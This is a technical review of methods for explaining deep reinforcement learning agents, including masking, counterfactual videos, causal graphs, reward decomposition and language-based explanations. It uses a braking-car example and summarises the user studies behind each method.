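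They also found that a method's performance depends considerably on what it is used to explain. A Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. A pedestrian on the road might lower the values of all the car's actions without changing which is best, and a map based on Q-values would still highlight the pedestrian. LangXRL largely avoids this problem by comparing action probabilities.

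*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses saliency maps to systematically study how agents' attention develops, instead of interpreting individual maps.

These replies make it more likely that the bright pixels affect the decision, but they do not show which feature of the pedestrian mattered. Finding that out requires an experiment in the simulator.

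### Contrasting the consequences

Masking explains a decision by what the agent observed. Other methods explain it by its consequences, simulating what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, start from a question such as "Why do you brake now instead of keeping your speed until the crossing?" They turn the alternative into a second policy by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values:

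$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

$Q_t$ contains the values the agent has learned, and $Q_I$ adds a bonus for the actions in the user's question. The bonus shrinks with the distance $d$ from the current state, by a factor of $e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$, so the agent gradually returns to its normal behaviour. The designer controls how long this takes by setting $\sigma$. Van der Waa and colleagues prefer this method to forcing the agent to follow the user's plan exactly, because the agent can still deviate from the plan where that is beneficial, and the simulation stays closer to what the agent would actually do.

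A model of the environment, learned separately if necessary, then simulates both policies for a number of steps. Classifiers translate the simulated states and actions into predefined terms such as "stopped" or "collision". The explanation lists either the consequences that only the agent's own policy has, or those plus the consequences that only the alternative has. If the car's policy leads to "stopped before the crossing" and the alternative leads to "collision", the shorter list leaves out the collision, which is the reason for braking.

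Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of explanations for a simple maze. Most participants preferred explanations of the agent's whole strategy to explanations of a single action, and detailed explanations to brief ones. The survey measured only preferences, and the researchers admit that the maze was so easy that the reason for a single step may have been obvious. They also warn that simulating several policies could take a lot of computation in larger environments. A later user study, *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), found that people often preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones and never did worse with them, at least when those were of reasonable length.

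*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) describes COViz, a method that uses video to show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. COViz makes the agent take its second-best action once and then follow its policy for a few more steps (seven in the study), before returning it to the original state and letting it continue as normal. In the study, the agent drives a car, and viewers watch both versions of the car drive away from the same spot.

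Researchers tested COViz on simulated motorway driving with three agents with different preferences for speed, lane changes and the right-hand lane. Participants had to work out the relative strength of each agent's preferences. Some also saw a reward decomposition, a bar chart that splits the expected reward of an action into its sources.

| Explanation | Correct, first study (115 people) | Correct, second study (49 people) |
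|---|---|---|
| Clips without further explanation | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| Both together | 64% | 63% |

The combination clearly worked best, though just over half of the participants in the second study ranked it last and some found it confusing. Amitai and colleagues describe the results for each method alone as better than random. This description is hard to follow because participants chose between two preferences, so guessing would be right half the time. The bar chart also needs an agent built to predict each kind of reward separately, so it can't be used with most trained agents.

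COViz's main weakness is that changing a single action often has little effect. At 50 km/h, a car that skips a tenth of a second of braking and then brakes as planned stops about 1.4 metres further on. Unless this happens at the last possible moment to brake, the two videos look almost the same. Amitai and colleagues had this problem when they chose states by the gap in Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, because the agents quickly returned to their original path. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead, which is close to what van der Waa and colleagues do.

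### Action influence models

Comparing outcomes doesn't show how an action leads to them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains the steps in between with an action influence model, a causal graph of variables in which each arrow is associated with an action. In the paper's simplified version of StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables, building a supply depot increases the number of depots. More depots allow a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings.

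A person draws the graph. During the agent's training, the method uses recorded states and actions to fit a regression equation to each arrow's effect. To answer "why?", it follows the arrows from the chosen action to the variables that bring reward, and reports only the first and last links to avoid overwhelming the user. To answer "why not?", it compares the actual situation with one in which the other action would have been best. For example, a user might ask why the StarCraft agent did not build barracks when it had one supply depot and three would have been ideal. The method answers that the agent is trying to get more depots so that it can destroy more enemy units and buildings.

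Madumal and colleagues checked the models by using them to predict the agent's next action in six environments. The best versions were right 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only 57% in BipedalWalker, a walking robot whose actions are continuous quantities. They then showed recordings of the StarCraft agent to 120 people in four groups and asked each person to make eight predictions of its next action. The group given causal explanations scored 10.9 points out of 16 on average, against 9.0 for the group given simpler explanations and 8.5 for the group given none. Participants got one point for answering "I don't know", so always giving that answer would have earned 8. The group given more detailed causal explanations scored 10.2, which was not significantly better than the group given no explanation.

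An action influence model does not include the agent's neural network. Its equations describe how actions affect the game, and its explanations rest on the assumption that the agent acts to bring about those effects. The faulty braking car with a discount factor of 0.3 hardly takes a future collision into account. If it braked anyway, the model's explanation would still be that it did so to slow down and avoid a collision. This mistake is dangerous for someone looking for faults, and prediction accuracy reveals it only if the agent's actions differ from the model's predictions.

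Another drawback is that someone has to draw the graph by hand. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes a version that learns the graph from data and can handle continuous actions.

### CausalXRL

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, see two remaining problems. Learning the graph through statistical independence tests is slow, and tying every arrow to an action makes little sense in strategy games, where dozens of units act at once. In their method, the arrows connect descriptions of the situation instead. For MicroRTS, a small strategy game for research, the descriptions chosen by experts were the numbers of units of each type on each side.

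CausalXRL replays recorded games and examines each ordered pair of variables, for example the blue side's barracks and its ranged units (soldiers who shoot from a distance). It trains a statistical model, a sum of many small regression trees called BART, to predict the change in ranged units from the number of barracks and all the other variables. It then asks the model what difference more barracks would make if everything else stayed the same:

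$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x] = f(1,x)-f(0,x)$$

$Y$ is the change in ranged units, $X$ stands for the other variables, and $f$ is the trained model. By default, 0 means an average number of barracks and 1 means one standard deviation more. Statisticians call the result a conditional average treatment effect and use it to estimate, for example, a drug's effect on patients of a certain age. BART produces a range of estimates, and CausalXRL draws an arrow only if the middle 95% of them are all above or all below zero. The calculation assumes that the variables include everything that affects both barracks and ranged units. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the time elapsed, since many numbers rise together as a game goes on.

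With $n$ variables there are about $n^2$ pairs to examine. Independence tests can take on the order of $n^{k+2}$ steps, where $k$ is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has in the true graph. For 14 variables and three neighbours, this is 196 against 537,824. The measured difference was smaller but still large. To test faithfulness, Zhang and colleagues used the graphs to predict the agents' actions and compared the results with a linear model and a decision tree:

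| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | Time to build graph: CausalXRL | Time: independence tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 0.1 s | 0.8–1.7 s |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 0.3 s | 5.1–12.6 s |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 0.5 s | 8.7–23.2 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 0.5 s | 7.4–20.9 s |

The decision tree did best in the simplest environment, and CausalXRL did best in the other three. The comparison somewhat favours CausalXRL, because the test left out all moments for which its graph contained no cause of the action. The graphs in this test also included the agent's action as a variable, whereas the graphs for explaining MicroRTS connect numbers of units, so good predictions in this test do not show that the MicroRTS graphs are right.

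Zhang and colleagues say that their graphs model the policy's behaviour and do not recover the agent's internal reasoning. This makes CausalXRL weaker than masking by Wu and colleagues' first strategy, since masking at least runs the agent's network. An arrow from barracks to ranged units may reflect the agent's strategy, the rules of the game (only barracks produce such units) or the opponent's reactions, and the graph does not distinguish between them.

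Eight experienced players of strategy games tried CausalXRL in an exploratory study. They answered all eight prediction questions correctly with a causal graph of the current situation, and four of eight without it, although they could still look at earlier moments of the game and at feature-importance scores. These are very small numbers, and some questions suited the graph unusually well. One question was which of the agent's unit types would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, which is close to asking which arrow leaves that variable in the graph.

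The graphs were also confusing at first. In one example, blue heavy units reduced the number of blue ranged units, and vice versa. One expert thought this was a contradiction until the experimenter explained that the agent has to choose between the two. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold for drawing arrows in their overall graph of the game from 95% to 99%, only three arrows disappeared, including the two between heavy and ranged units.

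## Explaining agents trained by different algorithms

Wu and colleagues say that their masking method depends on neither the task nor the RL algorithm. However, their formula compares action probabilities, and some algorithms do not produce any. Four widely used algorithms give an explanation tool different things to work with:

- **DQN** estimates a Q-value for each of a small number of actions and takes the highest.
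- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) trains one network, the actor, to output action probabilities. A second network, the critic, estimates how good the situation is overall but does not compare actions.
- **SAC** (soft actor-critic) is mostly for continuous actions such as steering angles. Its actor outputs a probability distribution over them, and its critic estimates the Q-value of any action.
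- **DDPG** (deep deterministic policy gradient) has the same kind of critic, but its actor outputs a single exact action.

Developers can combine any of these with a recurrent network. A tool that reruns such a policy must also restore the policy's memory first, or replay the episode from the start as LangXRL does. A surrogate tree fitted to single observations cannot imitate a policy with memory.

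### What each method needs

| Access | Agents that qualify | Questions users can ask | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded trajectories | All | What does the agent usually do in situations like this? | CausalXRL |
| A simulator | All | What would the agent do if the pedestrian turned round? | Atrey and colleagues' altered games |
| Action probabilities | PPO, SAC | How much did this object affect the choice? | LangXRL |
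| Q-values | DQN, SAC, DDPG | How much better is this action than that one? | HIGHLIGHTS |
| Network gradients | All agents with a neural network | Which inputs pushed the output up or down? | Grad-CAM |
| Reward code and a simulator | All | Which rewards and penalties will this action bring? | TalkToAgent |
| A change to training | Agents whose algorithm someone has adapted | Which rewards does the agent expect, and when? | Reward decomposition |

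Recordings are the least demanding option, and a company can supply them without revealing its network. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, explains a trained agent's decisions by showing videos of similar decisions from its past. But recordings cannot show what an agent would do in a situation it has never faced.

A gradient measures how much a network's output would change if one of its inputs or internal numbers changed slightly. Grad-CAM uses gradients to make a saliency map without covering any part of the image. It works on any image-processing network, whatever algorithm trained it, but only people who have the network itself can use it.

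### Masking with PPO, DQN and DDPG

For a PPO agent, LangXRL's formula works as intended, because the network already outputs probabilities.

A DQN agent needs an extra step. Suppose it gives braking a Q-value of 5.0 and keeping its speed 4.8. The usual way to turn such values into probabilities is the softmax function:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}}$$

The tool's developer picks the temperature $\tau$. A lower temperature gives more probability to the best action. At a temperature of 1, braking gets 0.55 and keeping speed gets 0.45. At 0.1, they get 0.88 and 0.12.

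The choice can change which object appears in the explanation. Suppose masking the pedestrian swaps the two Q-values, so the car would keep its speed. Masking a parked van instead leaves the Q-value for braking at 5.0 and lowers the one for keeping speed to 4.0, so the car would still brake.

| Temperature | Braking / keeping speed | Influence of pedestrian | Influence of van |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.018 |
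| 0.1 | 0.88 / 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 1, LangXRL would report that the car braked because of the van, although only the pedestrian affected what the car did. At the lower temperatures, it would name the pedestrian.

Researchers have used very different temperatures when converting Q-values for other purposes. The saliency method SARFA, from *Explain Your Move*, uses a softmax without a temperature, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1. In *Policy Distillation* (2015), Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues trained small networks to imitate DQN agents and found that 0.01 worked best. They explain that when an agent acts many times a second, most actions lead to nearly the same total reward, so small differences in Q-values determine which action it takes. *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2022) also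 recommends temperatures below 1. However, the best temperature for training an imitator may not suit an explanation.

No single temperature can suit all tasks, because Q-values have no fixed scale. If the designers of the braking car multiplied every reward by ten, the best action in each state would stay the same, but the Q-values would be ten times as large. This would have the same effect on the softmax as dividing the temperature by ten. Two cars that behave identically could therefore get different explanations. *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) notes that PPO avoids this problem because it trains its actor to output probabilities directly.

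One could also skip the softmax and give the DQN agent's chosen action a probability of 1, which matches how the agent behaves. An object then scores $\ln 2$ if masking it changes the action and 0 if it does not. In the example, this correctly identifies the pedestrian. But an object that nearly changed the decision gets the same score as one with no effect. Four participants in Wu and colleagues' user test had a deep Q-learning agent, and the paper does not specify which conversion LangXRL used for them.

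The formula doesn't work for a DDPG agent that steers, because the agent's policy puts all the probability on one angle. If masking an object changes that angle at all, the old and new distributions don't overlap and the influence is $\ln 2$, the maximum. A tree whose masking changes the angle from 2.0 to 2.1 degrees therefore gets the same score as a pedestrian whose masking changes it from 2 to 30 degrees. Since almost any change to the image alters the output slightly, nearly every object gets this score and LangXRL has no basis for choosing a cause.

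A SAC agent can have the same problem if its actions vary little. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) shows that as two bell curves move apart, their Jensen-Shannon divergence approaches $\ln 2$ and then barely changes. If the car's steering varies by only about 0.1 degrees, shifts of 1 and 10 degrees get almost the same score.

The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the probability has to move, would solve this. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) compares the two measures on distributions that do not overlap. The divergence is $\ln 2$ whatever the gap between them, while the Wasserstein distance equals the gap. In our example, the Wasserstein distance would be 0.1 degrees for the tree and 28 degrees for the pedestrian. However, someone has to decide how far apart the actions are, such as how many degrees of steering equal 1 m/s² of braking for a car that does both.

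Masking an object and rerunning the policy is possible with all these agents, but the score needs adapting to each kind. Scores from different kinds of agent are also not comparable, so a threshold for drawing arrows in the influence graph may suit a PPO agent but be useless for a DQN agent.

### Splitting the reward by type

Some methods give up generality to get information that no general tool can obtain. Reward decomposition is the best-known example. Most reward functions are sums of several parts, such as the braking car's penalties for early braking and for collisions. Normally the agent learns only the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train it to predict each part separately:

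$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The agent still picks the action with the highest total. To explain why it prefers action $a_1$ to $a_2$, the method subtracts the predictions for each reward type:

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Suppose the braking car is travelling at 50 km/h, 13.5 metres from a crossing pedestrian. It can brake fully now, or wait a tenth of a second and then brake fully, which is just too late. With Chae and colleagues' weights and a discount factor of 0.99, accurate predictions would be roughly:

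| Reward type | Brake now | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking penalty | −2.1 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| Collision penalty | 0 | −90 | +90 |
| Total | −2.1 | −91.5 | +89.4 |

The totals show only that braking is much better, while the parts show that the car brakes to avoid the collision penalty, despite a slightly higher braking penalty. For the faulty car with a discount factor of 0.3, the predicted collision penalty for waiting would be close to zero, so a developer could see at once that the agent was ignoring the collision.

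A full list becomes hard to read when there are many reward types. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a **minimal sufficient explanation**. For example, a car might choose one lane over another with these advantages and disadvantages: collision risk +6, lane position +3, comfort +1, travel time −6.5 and fuel −0.5. The disadvantages add up to 7. The method adds the largest advantages until their total exceeds 7, which takes collision risk and lane position (9 in total). It then looks for the fewest disadvantages that make both of these advantages necessary. Travel time is enough, because its 6.5 is more than collision risk alone could outweigh. The explanation is therefore that collision risk and lane position outweigh the longer travel time, and it leaves out comfort and fuel.

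How the agent learns the parts matters. An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), trains each part as if the agent would pursue only that reward from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. In the square directly below the treasure, the HRA agent walked into a wall until the episode ended. It did this because, as its separate predictions showed, it expected to collect the gold later and then the treasure, although its policy never went for the gold. Juozapaitis and colleagues' own method updates every part on the assumption that the agent will take the action with the best total. They proved that the parts then converge to the correct values in environments small enough for a table to hold all the values.

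*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses HRA in simulated motorway driving and reports that the agent learned about as well as one without decomposition. But an agent can drive well even when its predictions for the separate parts of the reward are wrong, if the errors cancel out or affect all actions equally.

Reward decomposition began with Q-learning, but MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended it to actor-critic algorithms such as SAC and DDPG. The critic gets one output per reward type, each output learns from its own reward, and the actor learns from the sum of the outputs. A simple version for SAC performed clearly worse than ordinary SAC, for two reasons. SAC uses the lower of two critics' estimates, and choosing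 the lower one separately for each reward type made the total too low. Training on different reward types also produced conflicting updates to the network. With both problems fixed, the method slightly exceeded SAC's overall performance across eight control tasks.

They also point out that a large prediction may have no effect on the decision. If a robot expects 50 points for staying upright whatever it does, that part has the biggest bar in the chart but doesn't affect its choice. Their **influence** measure is therefore how far the best action would move if one reward type were missing. This is a distance between actions, so it avoids the problem the masking formula has with continuous steering.

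A PPO agent's critic can learn to predict how good the situation is for each part of the reward, but these predictions do not compare one action with another. If an agent's only reward is 1 for winning a game, the reward has no parts to separate.

### Splitting the reward over time

Reward decomposition shows which rewards an agent expects but not when. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by time step instead. The network outputs the next $N$ expected rewards, plus one number for everything after that:

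$$Q(s,a) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}]}_{\text{now}} + \underbrace{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[r_{t+2}]}_{\text{next step}} + \dots + \underbrace{\gamma^{N-1}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{t+N}]}_{\text{step } N} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_{t+i+1}\Big]}_{\text{everything later}}$$

In one example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are similar, at 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The predicted discounted rewards at each time step are 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for up and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for down. Both routes bring 4 points before discounting, and the drone prefers the coins because they come sooner.

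Towers and colleagues applied this to Atari agents with $N = 40$. An agent playing Space Invaders predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, placing the first two precisely but spreading the third and fourth over several steps. In Breakout, Grad-CAM maps showed that the ball mattered most for the next reward and the bricks for the reward 40 steps away. In Seaquest, a submarine game, firing immediately and waiting led to the same reward a few steps apart, with no difference after that. A saliency map for the decision as a whole could not have shown these differences over time.

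Because these agents learned from rewards of 0 or 1, an expected reward of 0.7 means a 70% chance of scoring. The braking car's expected rewards can't be read as probabilities in this way, because an expected loss of 2.5 points in one step could be a 2.5% chance of a collision or one step of full braking at 50 metres. For future work, Towers and colleagues suggest splitting the prediction by both time and reward type, which would distinguish the two.

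The drawback is that the agent needs a different network output and has to learn to use it. Towers and colleagues did not start from scratch. They trained a new agent on the old one's recorded games and then let it play, which took about seven hours on one graphics processor. The new agents scored at least as well as the old ones:

| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
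| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

A better score is useful, but it also means that the new agent acts differently from the original. A developer who wants to know why the original agent made a strange move gets an explanation of a different agent, which might not have made it. The new agents' Q-values were close to the old ones', but Rusu and colleagues found that small differences in Q-values often decide the action. The method is therefore safest when developers build it in from the start.

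*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains the original agent without retraining it. The system needs the agent's policy network, the reward code and a simulator. A language model rewrites the reward code to return each part of the reward separately, and the simulator then shows which rewards the agent will receive and when, but not those it predicts. If a self-driving car had never learned that hitting pedestrians is penalised, the simulator would show a collision penalty of 100 points while the car's own prediction would be close to zero, and a developer looking for the fault would need both figures.

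### Explaining a recurring behaviour

In *BXRL* (March 2026), Rachum, Amitai and colleagues take a different approach to generality by first letting the user define what needs explaining. Their example is a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of all requests. No single recommendation is wrong, so explaining one would not help, and a summary of the whole policy would mostly describe things that work.

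They define a **behaviour measure** as any function that turns a policy into a number, with a higher number meaning more of the behaviour. For the braking car, one could use the average probability of not braking over a fixed set of observations in which a pedestrian is crossing 15 metres ahead:

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\pi(\text{no braking}\mid o)\right]$$

The question "Why does the car brake too late?" then becomes "Why is $m$ high?" Calculating $m$ requires only the policy's outputs for these observations, with no simulation.

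Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could answer such questions, though they did not implement any of them. The first finds the training experiences that pushed $m$ up by checking whether the gradient from each experience points in the same direction as the gradient of $m$. The second calculates how much each input contributes to $m$. The third searches for the smallest change to the policy that would bring $m$ down to a chosen level.

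One measure, demonstrated on a PPO agent in a motorway simulator, averages the agent's probability of taking the fatal action in six hand-picked situations, each two steps before a crash. The agent first learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 4% to 85%. It then learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the extra collisions.

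The definition covers any policy, but not all the methods work with every algorithm. A DQN agent always takes its top action, so a tiny change to the network usually leaves $m$ unchanged and the gradient is zero. The two gradient-based methods therefore do not work unless the developer applies a softmax and picks a temperature. The method that scores inputs does not need gradients, but it compares all possible combinations of inputs, which Rachum and colleagues consider practical only up to about 20 inputs.

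Choosing the observations is also difficult. In an example from Rachum and colleagues, one agent may change lanes to overtake when it is 20 metres behind the car in front, and another at 10 metres. If overtaking were measured from observations at 20 metres, the second agent would wrongly appear to overtake rarely.

### Working across tasks

A method that works with any algorithm may still need a lot of preparation for each new task. LangXRL needs an object detector that recognises the things that matter in the task, and a detector trained on street scenes will not find StarCraft units. ASQ-IT treats the agent as a black box, but users can only search recordings of the agent with predicates, which are true-or-false descriptions such as "the car is in lane 1". Someone has to define these predicates for each environment. CausalXRL needs experts to choose the variables.

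EARL, a counterfactual toolkit that Gajcin and colleagues published in August 2026, shows how much work it can take to explain agents trained by different algorithms. It is a software library for self-adaptive systems, which adjust themselves to changing conditions, and Gajcin and colleagues call its methods "completely model-agnostic". A wrapper around the agent lets every explanation method get the agent's decisions in the same way, and the library includes wrappers for DQN and PPO.

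Gajcin and colleagues had to modify the simulated bike-sharing environment to use EARL on it. They added a function to produce observations in the same format during training and explanation, converted the actions to the form EARL requires, and wrote a method for resetting the simulation to any earlier state. They also had to define which states are plausible. These changes don't depend on the algorithm, but they have to be made again for each new environment, such as a hospital or a data centre.

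In return, the simulator lets methods explain a decision through earlier or later events. One of EARL's methods looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision, and another goes back a few steps and looks for what would have had to happen differently. The generative method needs only recordings, but on average it changed about 69% of a state's features (26 of 38), while the best simulator-based method changed 31% (about 12). An explanation with 26 changes is hard to use even if every change is plausible.

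Methods that depend on the algorithm can be easier to move between tasks. SARFA needs Q-values, so it does not work with PPO, but *Explain Your Move* applies it to chess, Go and three Atari games. One of the chess agents was Stockfish, a conventional engine whose evaluations served as Q-values. Only the way of altering the input changes between tasks, for example removing a chess piece or blurring part of the screen. Like SARFA, Towers and colleagues' method needs no object detector, predicates or causal graph.

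A team may therefore need only one of the two kinds of generality in Wu and colleagues' third strategy. If it always uses DQN but works on many games, it would do better with SARFA. A team that tries many algorithms on a single driving simulator could build the predicates and the object detector once and reuse them with each algorithm.

### How widely researchers have tested these methods

| Method | Agents tested | Tasks |
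|---|---|---|
| LangXRL | DQN and others that the paper does not name | Driving simulator, StarCraft II |
| SARFA | Stockfish, a Go program, Atari agents | Chess, Go, three Atari games |
| Reward decomposition | Three variants of Q-learning and SARSA | Grid world, Lunar Lander |
| Reward decomposition for actor-critics | SAC | Eight control tasks |
| Temporal reward decomposition | DQN | Atari games |
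| TalkToAgent | SAC | One simulated system of four water tanks |
| BXRL | PPO | One driving simulator |
| EARL | PPO | One simulated bike-sharing scheme |

SARSA, in the third row, is similar to Q-learning, but it learns the value of what the agent does during training, including its random exploration.

The claims that these methods work across algorithms rest mostly on how the methods are designed. EARL's explanation methods may well work with any policy, but the published experiment used one PPO agent and a scheme with five stations. Kim and colleagues expect TalkToAgent to work with other actor-critic algorithms but tested only SAC. Neither the BXRL nor the EARL paper includes a user study, so it is also unknown whether people would find the explanations equally useful for different agents.

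A direct test would train several algorithms on the same task and compare each agent's explanations with a known answer. Juozapaitis and colleagues came closest to this. They used a grid world small enough to calculate the exact value of every reward type under each agent's policy, and compared these values with the ones the agents had learned. Two of the three training methods produced nearly perfect explanations, but the third, HRA, produced misleading ones. All three agents' predictions appeared in the same kind of bar chart, so a user could not have told from the chart which explanation to believe.

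## Putting explanations into words

LangXRL writes every explanation by filling the same template with a cause, a decision and a result. Other tools assemble longer texts from stock phrases, imitate human commentary, or use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text, to write the explanation. One recent tool also turns its explanations back into rules and compares those rules with the agent's behaviour. These approaches tend to produce different kinds of error.

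### Templates

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that lets robots summarise their policies and answer questions from the people who work with them. Hayes and Shah applied it to hand-written controllers, deep RL and tabular RL, which keeps a table of values instead of a neural network. The system needs a record of what the agent did and a set of predicates, each paired with a phrase.

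Suppose the braking car has three predicates and a user asks "When do you brake?" The system looks up every recorded moment at which the car braked and notes which predicates were true. Say it finds three combinations:

| Pedestrian in the road | Less than 15 metres away | Driving faster than 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes |

Reading out every row would be tedious, so the system looks for the shortest logical expression that is true in exactly these cases. This is called Boolean minimisation. The standard method, the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, searches for two rows that differ in only one predicate and drops that predicate, since its value makes no difference. The first two rows merge into "in the road and less than 15 metres away", and the first and third into "in the road and driving faster than 30 km/h". When nothing more will merge, the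 algorithm picks the fewest expressions that cover all the rows. A template then joins them: *I brake when a pedestrian is in the road and less than 15 metres away, or when a pedestrian is in the road and I am driving faster than 30 km/h.*

The computation needed for minimisation grows quickly with the number of predicates. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) puts its computational complexity at about $3^n/n$ for $n$ predicates, which is roughly 5,900 for 10 predicates and 174 million for 20.

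The method also ignores how often something happened. If the car has braked at least once in each of the eight possible combinations, the shortest expression is "always", which is not a useful explanation. Terra and colleagues had this problem with Hayes and Shah's method on two standard test tasks, CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and MountainCar (getting a weak car up a hill), where it produced no explanation at all. Because the method handles each action separately, it can also give the same condition for two different actions, so the user can't tell which one the agent will take.

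Template text usually errs by leaving out or blurring what matters, and rarely by describing something that did not happen. It cannot mention anything that has no predicate, and a badly placed threshold hides the point at which the agent changes its behaviour. If the car starts braking at 20 metres but the predicate splits distances at 15 metres, the car will seem to brake at some long distances and not at others for no reason.

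### Imitating human commentary

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, treated explanation as translation from the state of a game into English. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river with floating logs. From 225 pairs of moves and comments, they wrote a grammar that could produce a suitable sentence for any move. They then trained a type of neural network common in machine translation to produce these sentences from each move and the board before and after it.

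On three maps, the network's sentence matched the right grammar rule 69% to 80% of the time, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule. In a separate study, people found these explanations more satisfying than those of a robot that only announced its moves or one that displayed numerical values. The accuracy figure measures whether a sentence fits the situation according to a grammar based on human comments, and neither result shows why an agent moved.

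In a follow-up paper, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained the network on real comments. Sixty people played a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after each move so they could explain it aloud. Speech recognition transcribed more than 2,000 explanations, which the players could correct. A typical output for a move to the left was "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log."

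The network receives the board, the frog's position, the last move and the number of lives left, but no Q-values, action probabilities or other information from inside the agent. Two agents that make the same move in the same situation therefore get the same explanation, even if one has learned to reach the next log and the other has a bug that always makes it go left. Wu and colleagues call this pitfall subjectivism.

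Ehsan and colleagues call these texts "rationales", meaning justifications based on how a human would think, and acknowledge that they need not reveal the agent's real decision process. They suggest adding other methods where users need a deeper or more technical account. They defend rationales by pointing out that people also explain their actions without full access to their own motives, and that others still find such explanations useful. But people are explaining decisions they made themselves, while a rationale comes from a second network that had no part in the agent's decision.

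In their first user study, 128 people rated the network's explanations of five moves above comments picked at random from the collection, but below the best human comments. The five moves came from human players, so the study shows that the network can write plausible explanations of human moves. It did not test how well such explanations would fit an RL agent.

A second study, with 65 people, compared two versions of the network. One received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, a limited view that Ehsan and colleagues chose because an RL agent could learn to play well with it. The other received the whole board and wrote longer explanations, which mentioned, for example, that the logs further up would not arrive in time.

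| Question | Preferred limited view | Preferred whole board |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want after a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

Participants thought the whole-board explanations showed more foresight. But an agent that sees only the squares around it cannot take distant logs into account, so these more popular explanations would be less truthful for such an agent.

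### Language models that write from data

An LLM can write fluent explanations without any training on human comments, but it needs information about the agent, and the quality of the explanations depends heavily on that information.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use an LLM to explain an agent's decisions from a surrogate decision tree. They first fit the tree to the agent's states and actions, much as VIPER does. To explain a decision, they follow the tree from the first question to the final action and turn this path into text with a template. They then prompt the LLM with this text, a description of the task, a note on what the path means and a few example explanations.

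They tested this in a simulated search and rescue mission, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats the victims. Suppose the engineer walks east. It could be going to clear rubble, or exploring all the rooms first. If the decision path contains only questions about unexplored rooms, the LLM can infer that the engineer is exploring and ignoring the rubble for now.

To test whether the path made a difference, they also gave GPT-4 either a sample of the agent's states and actions or no information about its behaviour. They checked the explanations by hand for ambiguous situations like this one. For an agent that explored first, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 cases with the path and in none of 20 with either alternative. Without the path, it assumed that the agent would clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as possible. An LLM that lacks information about an agent tends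 to describe what a sensible agent would do, which is particularly unhelpful to somebody looking for a fault.

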